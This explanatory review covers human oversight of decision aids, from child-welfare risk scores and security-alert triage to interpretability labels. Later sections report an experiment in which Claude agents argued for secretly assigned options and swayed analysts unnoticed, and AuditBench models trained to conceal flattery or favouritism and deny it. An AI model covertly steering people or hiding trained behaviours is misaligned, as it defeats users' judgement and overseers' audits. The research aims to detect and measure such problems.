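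Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They instead examine how decisions changed when screeners got the score, using reports from 2010 to 2019. The gap in screening between reports involving Black and white children shrank by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. The gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or 48%. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool. The change in screening is also much larger than the 0.7 points in the table, which may be partly because the studies cover different years and one counts reports while the other counts children.

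These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. The tool alone would widen the gap, but screeners who use it may have a slightly smaller gap than those who don't. Rittenhouse and colleagues found this reduction mainly among the highest scores, where investigation is the default. The pressure to follow the score, which critics dislike, may therefore have helped narrow the gap.

A default may not be necessary, however. Grimon and Mills studied a similar tool in another county, where teams' access to the score was randomized. A worker read the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score, and the team then had to reach a unanimous decision. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced racial disparities, mainly among low-risk children, and hospital stays for child injuries. Only 4% of the children in that county's system were Black, so the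 result may not carry over to Allegheny.

### Objections and the county's replies

Families also differ in how much the county knows about them. Several screeners said that the tool scores families who use public services too high and families who can pay for private ones too low. A parent's visits to a private therapist, for example, don't appear in the county's records. The American Civil Liberties Union found that households with disabled residents got higher scores, according to the database entry *Incident 502*. The county has replied that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families, as Cheng and colleagues note. The tool stopped using benefit records in November 2018, but a supervisor pointed out that other public records, such as mental-health or criminal records, could still raise the same families' scores.

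In response to the objection about pressure, the county says the tool should "support, not replace" professional judgement. The high override rate is evidence that people have a choice. Still, a screener can investigate a mandatory report without special approval, while a supervisor must defend a decision to close it, so the rule makes over-reliance easier than under-reliance.

Caseworkers elsewhere seem to resist such pressure. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and rarely changed their decisions to match the scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. Ignoring middle scores may do little harm, because a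 middle score hardly changes the odds. The caseworkers' reasons for rejecting extreme scores don't show whether they were right to reject them.

The county also cites its evaluations. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), of Stanford University, found that accuracy improved for children whom screeners sent for investigation and may have fallen slightly for the others. A second evaluation compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that screeners investigated fewer low-risk children and substantially more high-risk ones, and that removals after investigation fell.

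Most of the later period fell within the Covid-19 pandemic, which could have changed both reports and removals. The evaluators therefore also looked at reports that the law requires the county to investigate, which the tool could not affect. Removals fell by less in this group, and the change was not statistically significant. The county treats this as a sign that the tool contributed to the larger fall among other reports. But a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in a smaller one don't establish that the falls differed. The county also reports "suggestive evidence" that the racial gap in removals disappeared, though its table does not mark that result as significant.

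### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

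Allegheny's tool would fit that description, but the Act doesn't govern how an American county screens its own residents. Even in Europe, such a tool might not count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers decisions about public benefits and services but doesn't name child-protection screening. Article 14 also doesn't address the tendency to reject correct outputs. Awareness of automation bias would not have been enough for Allegheny's screeners to spot the false zeros, because they also needed access to the records and permission to disagree.

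The duty was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

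## Security and intelligence analysts with language-model assistants

Language-model assistants give analysts reasons in fluent sentences, but often no number to show how likely those sentences are to be right. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, saw a number and had to look for the reasons behind it in the call and the county's records. Security analysts, who protect computer networks, already use these assistants, and researchers have tested similar tools on soldiers training in military intelligence.

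### Thousands of alerts, few attacks

A *security operations centre* (SOC) monitors an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. Detection software raises an alert when something looks suspicious, and analysts decide what to do about it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the volume at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Many of the rest are *benign triggers*, where a detection rule has correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. For example, an administrator who copies a thousand files at midnight for a planned backup may look just like a thief to an analyst who doesn't know about the backup.

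First-line analysts either close an alert or escalate it to more senior colleagues. According to Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs in the SOC*, an analyst usually makes a quick judgment about whether the alert is relevant, checks for related signals, gathers data about the surrounding activity and then weighs the evidence of a break-in. A colleague who investigates a needless escalation will discover the mistake, but a closed alert may get no further review, so an analyst who wrongly closes one may never find out.

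The detection software may show the analyst a label, a rank or a probability. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) calls the probability "confidence", but it is a risk score. Even a low score can justify an investigation, because a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

### A display built around the cost of a miss

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a display that gives missed attacks more weight than false alarms. It shows a calibrated probability, a label for low, medium or high uncertainty, and a recommendation to escalate or close the alert. The display recommends escalation when the probability is above a threshold, which is calculated as in Agarwal and colleagues' model of radiologists. Chowdhury and Tanvir count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%.

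They tested the idea on a public collection of labelled network traffic with two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest. No analysts took part. A fixed rule stood in for the analyst under each display:

| Display and simulated rule | Classifier | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label only: escalate at 50%** | Logistic regression | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
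| | Random forest | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| **Raw probability: escalate at 70%** | Logistic regression | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| | Random forest | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| **Proposed display: escalate at 9.1%** | Logistic regression | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| | Random forest | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Much of the proposed display's large apparent advantage follows from the simulation's decision rules. An analyst who escalates at 9.1% will nearly always miss fewer attacks than one who waits for 50%, whatever the display. The simulation assumes that analysts would follow the recommendation, which is the assumption that most needs testing. It also assumes that analysts who see a raw probability wait for 70% before escalating. Even so, with the random forest, the raw probability did slightly better than the label alone, although Chowdhury and Tanvir describe it as worse.

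The display labels alerts between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain, and a safety rule escalates them even if they fall below the cost threshold. That threshold is 9.1%, so the rule never has any effect. The same is true for the other cost ratios that Chowdhury and Tanvir tried, which give thresholds between about 5% and 17%. Meanwhile, an alert at 9%, where the choice between closing and escalating is closest, is labelled "low uncertainty", which an analyst could easily take as permission to close it. Centring the uncertainty label on the threshold would avoid this problem.

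A working centre would also have to recalibrate the probabilities, because real attacks are rare and the test data contained many (one simulated analyst missed 32,490). If half the test records were attacks, a score of 9.1% would mean a risk of about 1 in 10,000 in a centre where one alert in a thousand is real. Without recalibration, analysts would escalate many harmless alerts.

Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a trial with people but have not yet run it, citing limited resources and the need for ethics approval. They plan to have 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners each judge the same alerts with all three displays.

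### What analysts asked a language model

A language model can also help analysts understand what an alert refers to. Singh and colleagues studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. From May 2023 to March 2024, the analysts could ask GPT-4, an OpenAI model, questions through a web page. They sent 3,090 usable queries, and the researchers classified each by subject, purpose and wording.

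About 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious", while half asked for some form of explanation. By wording, 21% of queries asked what something does, 15% asked for a definition and 14% asked for an explanation. Another 16% asked the model to edit or summarise text. The most common subject was computer commands, which an analyst might find in an alert and not recognise. Of the 950 queries about commands, only 3% asked for a verdict, and these came from seven people.

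Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. The low share of verdict requests fits that conclusion, but it could also reflect the model's limited access to information. The model had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. Analysts therefore had little reason to ask it whether the copying was an attack, since it had no data on whether an administrator had planned a backup for midnight.

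An analyst who asks a model only what a command does can also get a strong hint that it is hostile. When analysts asked for explanations, the answers often included the command's likely purpose, any suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps. One answer summed up a command as "trying to login" as a particular user without a password.

The logs are not enough to measure how much such hints mattered. Singh and colleagues did not systematically classify the model's answers and had no data on whether the answers or the investigations were accurate. The 4% therefore measures only how often analysts asked for a judgement, not how often they received one or acted on it. To measure the model's influence, researchers would need to know what the same analyst would have decided after a different answer.

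Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 fell into the lowest-use group. Thirteen people stopped within two months, most without having shown any sign of frustration. But one stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped as soon as the model refused a request. Two others also got apparently wrong answers but kept using the model for months. All the analysts had volunteered for the pilot, so colleagues who distrusted the model from the start may be missing from the logs.

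Other security workers describe similar habits. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit. Posters mostly described language models as aids to their own decisions, less often as systems that sort alerts under human supervision, and only rarely as systems that respond to attacks without supervision. Their reasons for caution included unreliable answers and the time it takes to check them. The researchers could not verify the posters' claimed jobs, and the posts may not reflect what people do at work.

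### When the assistant closes the alert itself

Some newer systems also let language-model agents search the logs and close alerts. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising such an agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack, without human analysts. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack. An analyst who saw only escalated alerts would not have seen these.

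The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. When their searches returned no records, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty search is evidence of safety only if the same search would probably have found something during a real attack. NET-VISA accounts for this when seismic stations detect nothing, but the agents made no comparable check.

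Asking an agent to review its own decisions increased its errors. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors, and another corrected 25 but introduced 132 errors. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them, with stricter requirements for closing an alert than for escalating it. This system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts.

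That result may not carry over to a harder case. Two detection rules, both about web-server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An analyst who escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The designers also tested the new system on the same alerts they had used to diagnose the older methods. An intruder who behaves like an ordinary employee would be a better test of both the agents and the analysts who supervise them.

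### Agents with a secret preference

To study the question that eSentire's logs left open, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, randomly varied the assistant's advice and recorded what analysts then decided. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, the study was published on 27 October 2026. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which means using data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

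The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. Two of these choices were whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, and whether to calculate the effect for all farms or only for those in the programme. For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agents to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the assigned preferences.

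Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, so without its influence they would have agreed with it about half the time. If the coin favoured each option equally often, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it. The influence was strong on every choice. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives agreement rates of 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for the weighting of the data, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the choice of farms.

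Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The judge-first arrangement makes the agent's influence visible, but it did not stop most of these analysts from changing their minds when the agent disagreed.

The analysts also did not usually record where their reasons came from. Afterwards, 77% of them used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% named the AI as the source. Of those who answered a closing questionnaire, 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the others. A supervisor who read the agent's advice and then the analyst's explanation might therefore count one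 argument as two independent opinions.

Following the agent was not over-reliance in the strict sense, since both options were reasonable and neither choice was an error. An analyst with no strong view might sensibly accept a good argument for either option and save effort for harder questions. The risk is greater when many analysts use the same model. Two analysts who choose between two equally good options at random will agree half the time. If each follows an agent 86% of the time and both agents favour the same option, they will agree about 76% of the time. Over four such choices, the chance that they agree on all four rises from 6% to about 33%, if the choices are independent. A reader who saw two teams reach the same result by the same method would then overestimate how strongly the second team's work confirmed the first's.

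The final recommendation depended less on the agent. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach, according to Mediafax. With about 25 people in each group, a difference of this size could be due to chance. By that stage the analysts could compare numerical results with a threshold for success, which gave them firmer evidence than an argument. The agent could still affect those results by influencing the earlier choices of method.

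The median time was 65 minutes for analysts with an agent and 90 for those without one. Three of the 50 who used an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who did not. These figures are weak evidence that the agent helped, because the analysts chose their own group and those who worked without AI had less experience on average.

The researchers made the agents' preferences stronger than usual so that they could measure the effect, which may be smaller in everyday work. They tested one task in one profession with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its products, which is more reason to question the favourable findings on speed and errors than the finding that its product steers experts without their noticing, but independent researchers should try to replicate both. A security analyst with minutes to judge an alert might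 give in to an agent more readily than these analysts did, or might have seen enough similar alerts to ignore it.

The researchers suggest, among other remedies, that agents present the case for both options. This would have left the four choices to the analysts but given them more to read. It would help less when an alert really is malicious, because a balanced presentation could make a weak innocent explanation look as good as the right one.

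### Military intelligence under time pressure

The four choices in the Anthropic experiment had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether an assistant makes analysts more accurate. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, came closer to testing this. They recruited 30 German soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies and excluded one for technical reasons. They randomly assigned 14 to use an AI tool called deepCOM and 15 to use the same interface with its AI functions switched off.

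Each soldier had 30 minutes to report on the April 2017 poison-gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using a database of 50 news articles in several languages. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. One group used an AI tool that answered questions in full sentences with references to the articles, summarised each article, and highlighted the names of people, places and organisations. The other group had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without AI or a time limit, taking almost four hours on average, and their answers served as the standard.

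The soldiers first answered factual and analytical questions. Those with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and those without scored 11.5. The benefit was clearest for questions with short factual answers, such as how many people had been injured. The researchers found no significant difference on questions that called for an argument. In the last five minutes, the soldiers rated how likely various statements about the attack were to be true. Those with AI gave ratings about 18% closer to the experts' (p = 0.047), though the difference was significant on only two of six groups of statements.

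The soldiers also rated their confidence in these judgements as low, moderate or high. The AI made no significant difference to these ratings, which surprised Nitzl and colleagues because it had improved the answers. They suggest that soldiers in both groups felt they had not had time to look at everything. Another possible explanation is that the soldiers used NATO's scale, which ties confidence to the quality of the information and requires good evidence from more than one method of collection for a high rating. Both groups had the same 50 articles, and finding the relevant paragraph faster does not make its source more reliable, so the soldiers with AI may have been right not to feel more confident.

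The experiment was small, and the researchers measured accuracy as closeness to the judgments of seven experts, who also had to judge a disputed event. The experiment did not measure over-reliance, because the researchers did not compare what soldiers did after right and wrong answers from the tool. One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

### Likelihood and confidence are different things

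The soldiers rated both *likelihood*, which is how probable an event is, and *analytic confidence*, which is how well the available evidence supports the likelihood estimate. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, or have little confidence in an estimate of 90% that depends on one questionable informant.

Suppose two analysts each put the chance of an attack at 70%. The first has found 10 comparable situations, of which 7 led to an attack, and the second has found 1,000, of which 700 did. Both then learn of five more comparable situations, none of which led to an attack. The first analyst's estimate falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%, while the second's stays at almost 70%. A commander who must act at once should treat the two original estimates alike. If there is time to wait, the first estimate is a reason to collect more information, because new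 evidence could easily change it.

The American intelligence agencies make the same separation in Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for analytic work. It requires analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement. It also gives the words for likelihood fixed ranges, as NATO does, but the ranges differ:

| Wording | NATO | United States |
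|---|---|---|
| **Highly likely / very likely** | Over 90% | 80–95% |
| **Likely** | 60–90% | 55–80% |
| **Even chance** | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| **Unlikely** | 10–40% | 20–45% |
| **Highly unlikely / very unlikely** | Under 10% | 5–20% |

The American scale has two more steps, "almost certain" and "almost no chance", for the extremes. An event with an 85% chance is therefore "likely" in a NATO report and "very likely" in an American one. Readers who know which scale applies can still work out the approximate probability. Nitzl and colleagues note that without a scale, the meaning of such words depends heavily on the individual analyst.

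Directive 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Readers may take "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is very likely, when it means that good evidence supports a probability of 55% to 80%.

### What fluent prose leaves out

A language model that has no such instructions can easily merge the two. If an assistant writes that "the evidence strongly suggests the intruder is still in the network", this could mean a 95% chance based on one log entry or a 70% chance based on twenty. The analyst can't tell whether to act now or look for more logs. The assistant's calibration can't be checked either, because "strongly suggests" has no agreed probability to compare with how often such claims turn out to be true.

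For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an intruder is present, a calibrated confidence score from the assistant gives the likelihood, but not how good the evidence is or what further checks might change the answer. The assistant could give its estimate in one field and list the supporting sources and any failed searches in another. The analyst could then judge the evidence separately, which is hard to do when a single paragraph mixes it with the estimate.

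Readers also tend to take fluent explanations as a sign of accuracy. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared models' confidence in their answers, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, with people's estimates of how likely the same answers were to be right. People made these estimates after reading each answer with an explanation. With the models' normal explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did, so the probabilities contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

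Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This could matter in a security centre. In eSentire's logs, the average answer was 161 words long and the average query 25. An analyst who asks about an unfamiliar command gets a detailed account of its parts and may take the detail as evidence that the conclusion is right.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to express more doubt when the model's internal confidence was low. People's estimates moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that an assistant can convey uncertainty in ordinary sentences, as long as the wording matches a measure of the model's confidence.

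The experiments used general-knowledge and exam-style questions with known answers, and the readers were not professional analysts. An investigation is harder because the assistant may have high confidence about what a command does but no information about who was authorized to run it. Careful wording also can't be more informative than the model's internal confidence. If that confidence is high for a wrong answer, the revised explanation will state the error confidently. If it is low for a right answer, an expression of doubt may lead the analyst to reject good advice, as the low-confidence labels did in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment with puzzles.

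## Researchers who read the internal signals of language models

A language-model assistant's text reveals little about how the model produced it, so interpretability researchers study the model's internal activity. Like the other analysts, they work from a signal, which is this activity, and a scored output, which is a short description of what one part of the activity responds to.

### From activity to features

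A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token with long lists of numbers. Many of these numbers are *activations* of neurons, the small units that make up the network. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things.

A *feature* is a recurring pattern of activity across many neurons, which ideally corresponds to one idea. Researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few patterns at a time. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built one for a model that sorts news articles by topic. At the layer they studied, the model represents each token with 768 numbers. The autoencoder had 6,144 features but could use only eight for each token. One feature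 was active on sports statistics. An autoencoder doesn't name its features, so someone has to read the texts that activate each one and work out what they have in common.

People are too slow to do this for the largest autoencoders, which have millions of features. In a user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average for two features of an image model. At that pace, a million features would take one person about a century of full-time work. Automated labelling is much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 and about $200,000 with earlier methods.

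### A public dashboard

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page, or *dashboard*, for each feature. The page shows the texts that activate the feature most, basic statistics, and the words that the feature makes the model more or less likely to produce next. A machine-written label appears at the top left. Some labels have a score of up to 100, and clicking the score shows how it was produced. Users can also write their own labels, test their own texts, and strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's output changes.

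The label is on the screen before a researcher has read any of the texts, so it can influence how the researcher reads them. It may also affect which features the researcher finds, because Neuronpedia lets users search 50 million features and other patterns by the meaning of their labels. A researcher who searches for "deception" will miss a relevant feature if its label is wrong. The site's other kind of search avoids this problem by running a text through the model and listing the features that respond most.

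One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, *np_max-act-logits*, shows a language model the 24 tokens around a feature's peak activation and the ten words the feature promotes most. The site warns that automatic labelling often gets features wrong. A newer approach, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to write a label directly from the numbers that define a feature. Researchers don't need to collect example texts to produce a label this way, but they still need texts to check it.

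### How a label gets its score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced *simulation*, the first widely used method for scoring explanations of single neurons. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of a neuron based on texts marked with the neuron's activations. A model then used the explanation, without the activations, to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

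Suppose the real activations for the four words "She tuned her guitar" are 0, 0, 0 and 9. A prediction of 0, 0, 0 and 5 scores a perfect 1, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. A prediction of 0, 0, 5 and 5 scores 0.58, because it also includes activity on "her". In practice, the calculation pools the tokens from all the texts.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older language model. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

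In *detection*, a simpler method, a judge model gets the label and a mixture of texts and has to pick the texts that activate the feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, partly because it takes less compute per text, which makes it practical to test weaker activations as well as strong ones. It is also less strict, since the judge doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature. A related method, *fuzzing*, marks some tokens in each text, and the judge has to decide whether the marked tokens fit the label.

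### A label that fits only the strongest activations

Suppose a feature responds to musical instruments, most strongly to guitars, and is active on 1,000 texts in a collection. The labelling model receives only the strongest examples, so it labels the feature "guitars".

| Activation | Texts | Texts about guitars | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| **Medium** | 400 | 80 | 20% |
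| **Weak** | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |

A detection test uses ten of the texts that activate the feature most strongly and ten random texts that don't activate it. The judge picks every text about guitars and gets all 20 right. If the ten activating texts came from the full range of activation strengths instead, the judge would recognise only about two of them and get about 12 out of 20 right, little better than chance.

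Suppose a researcher sees this feature become active while the model reads a new document. If the document resembles those in the collection, there is only a 19% chance that it is about guitars, even though the label scored 100% on the strongest texts. Wrongly assuming that a document is about guitars would be harmless, but the same mistake with a feature labeled "intent to deceive" could mislead an investigation.

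Paulo and colleagues found that showing the labelling model texts from all levels of activation sometimes causes the opposite problem, labels that are too broad to be useful. For a feature that activates on musical instruments, the label "music" would be too broad because it also covers singers and concert halls, which don't activate the feature. A detection test might not reveal this because few random texts are about music.

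Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, describe a similar failure in simulation scores. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's method tested a label on five top-activating texts and five random ones. If 1% of all texts contain "2001", the five random texts have only about a 5% chance of exposing the mistake. If they don't, the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

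### What a score of 0.8 means

A label's score measures how well its description fits a particular sample of texts. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean the label has an 80% chance of being right. To calibrate the scores, researchers would have to test many labels at every score against an agreed standard of correctness.

Huang and colleagues tested a sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 OpenAI neuron explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted the explanation, and the researchers searched a large collection of text for other sentences that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the examples that fitted the explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the examples that activated it fitted the explanation. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not to "Thursday".

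Among these 300 explanations, the score correlated at −0.1 with a combined measure of both kinds of accuracy, so a researcher could not have used it to tell better explanations from worse ones. The correlation might have been stronger if the sample had included explanations with low scores. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero, which is a strict test for an explanation written to fit strong activations. Their results concern single neurons in GPT-2 and labels from 2023, so the error rates may not apply to features found by autoencoders. But the weakness in the scoring method applies to any label tested mainly on the strongest examples.

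### How much of a score is luck

A score also depends on which texts happen to be in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features per experiment in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means the differences are mostly noise. The table gives Pythia's figure first, then Apertus's.

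| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random draw of activating texts** | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| **Text collection** | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| **Model that writes the label** | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| **Wording of the label** | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded a label, which suggests that these methods respond to its meaning. Fuzzing scores changed more. Under every method, however, the features ranked differently when the researchers drew a new random sample of texts from the same collection. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who uses such scores for triage and studies only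 the top features may therefore be choosing them largely by luck.

Some of the variation between collections may be real, because a feature for programming terms should behave differently in computer code and in Wikipedia articles. That can't explain why scores also differed between two general collections of web text. Average scores were much steadier, so they can make individual scores seem more reliable than they are.

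A high score can also come from the way the test is built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the results of 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, was right 97.9% of the time, with activating and non-activating texts weighted equally. The language models that did the scoring were right 83.8% of the time.

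The site had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring software's code. If the marks in non-activating texts were actually in random places, the rule's accuracy would fall to 88.0%, no longer clearly better than that of the language models. A second rule only counts the marks, so their positions don't affect it, and it was right 96.9% of the time. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, non-activating texts have the same proportion of tokens highlighted as activating ones, which should have made counting the marks much less useful.

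Chen's study shows that a high fuzzing score alone isn't evidence that the judge model used the label. It doesn't show that the judges took these shortcuts. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, their answers rarely matched it. One remedy is to score each feature again with another feature's label. Chen did this for simulation on 49 features, using texts cut at random places. One model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones, so the labels did contain information, but much less than a perfect description would.

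### Checking a label

The labelling model is often given only texts that activate a feature strongly, so researchers can use texts that activate it weakly to check the label. A researcher can hide the label, read texts from the whole range of activation strengths, write a description and then compare it with the label. This applies the judge-first arrangement to features. It takes minutes per feature, which is practical for the few features that matter to a conclusion but not for millions.

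Researchers can next check the label by writing new texts. For the feature labelled "guitars", they would try texts about violins, singers and guitar shops as well as guitars. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* warns that the strongest examples can mislead, and introduces the site's tool for testing texts.

New texts can mislead too if they leave out context. Kerrigan and colleagues gave five doctoral students half an hour to explore the news-sorting model with a dashboard that showed short extracts. Copying an extract into the dashboard's test box didn't always reproduce the activation, because the activation could depend on words outside the extract. The students often asked to see whole articles, which they needed, for example, to tell whether the model had sorted an article wrongly or the supposedly correct answer was wrong.

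Neither check shows what a feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" would fit in either case, and its score would be the same. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and observe the model's output.

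Paulo and colleagues used this kind of experiment to score feature labels. The model continues the same prompts with and without a change to the feature, and a judge model estimates how much more likely the label seems given the changed text than the unchanged text. A strong enough change can make the model produce the same words whatever the prompt, which would make almost any feature look easy to explain, so the researchers recommend comparing features using changes of equal strength.

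They also found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6, so a researcher who discarded features with low detection scores would have missed it. Discarding it would have been under-reliance if its label had correctly described its effect on the output.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran causal tests of OpenAI's neuron explanations. In one kind of test, they gave a model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those for the year 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations and scores changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by their measured responses to relevant words did far better. The explanations were poor guides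 to which neurons to change, although a concept spread over hundreds of neurons is hard to capture with any method that describes them one at a time.

### Finding hidden flaws

Researchers use *auditing games* to test whether labelled features help an auditor discover something wrong with a model. They train a flaw into a model and ask the auditor to find it. In most recent tests, the auditor is an AI agent.

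In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and trained them not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit with any type of model.

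The agent sometimes failed even when a tool had found relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons: the agent underused some tools, could not separate useful results from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a guess about the behaviour. Human auditors might make the same mistakes, but they might also be better at recognising an important clue among many irrelevant labels.

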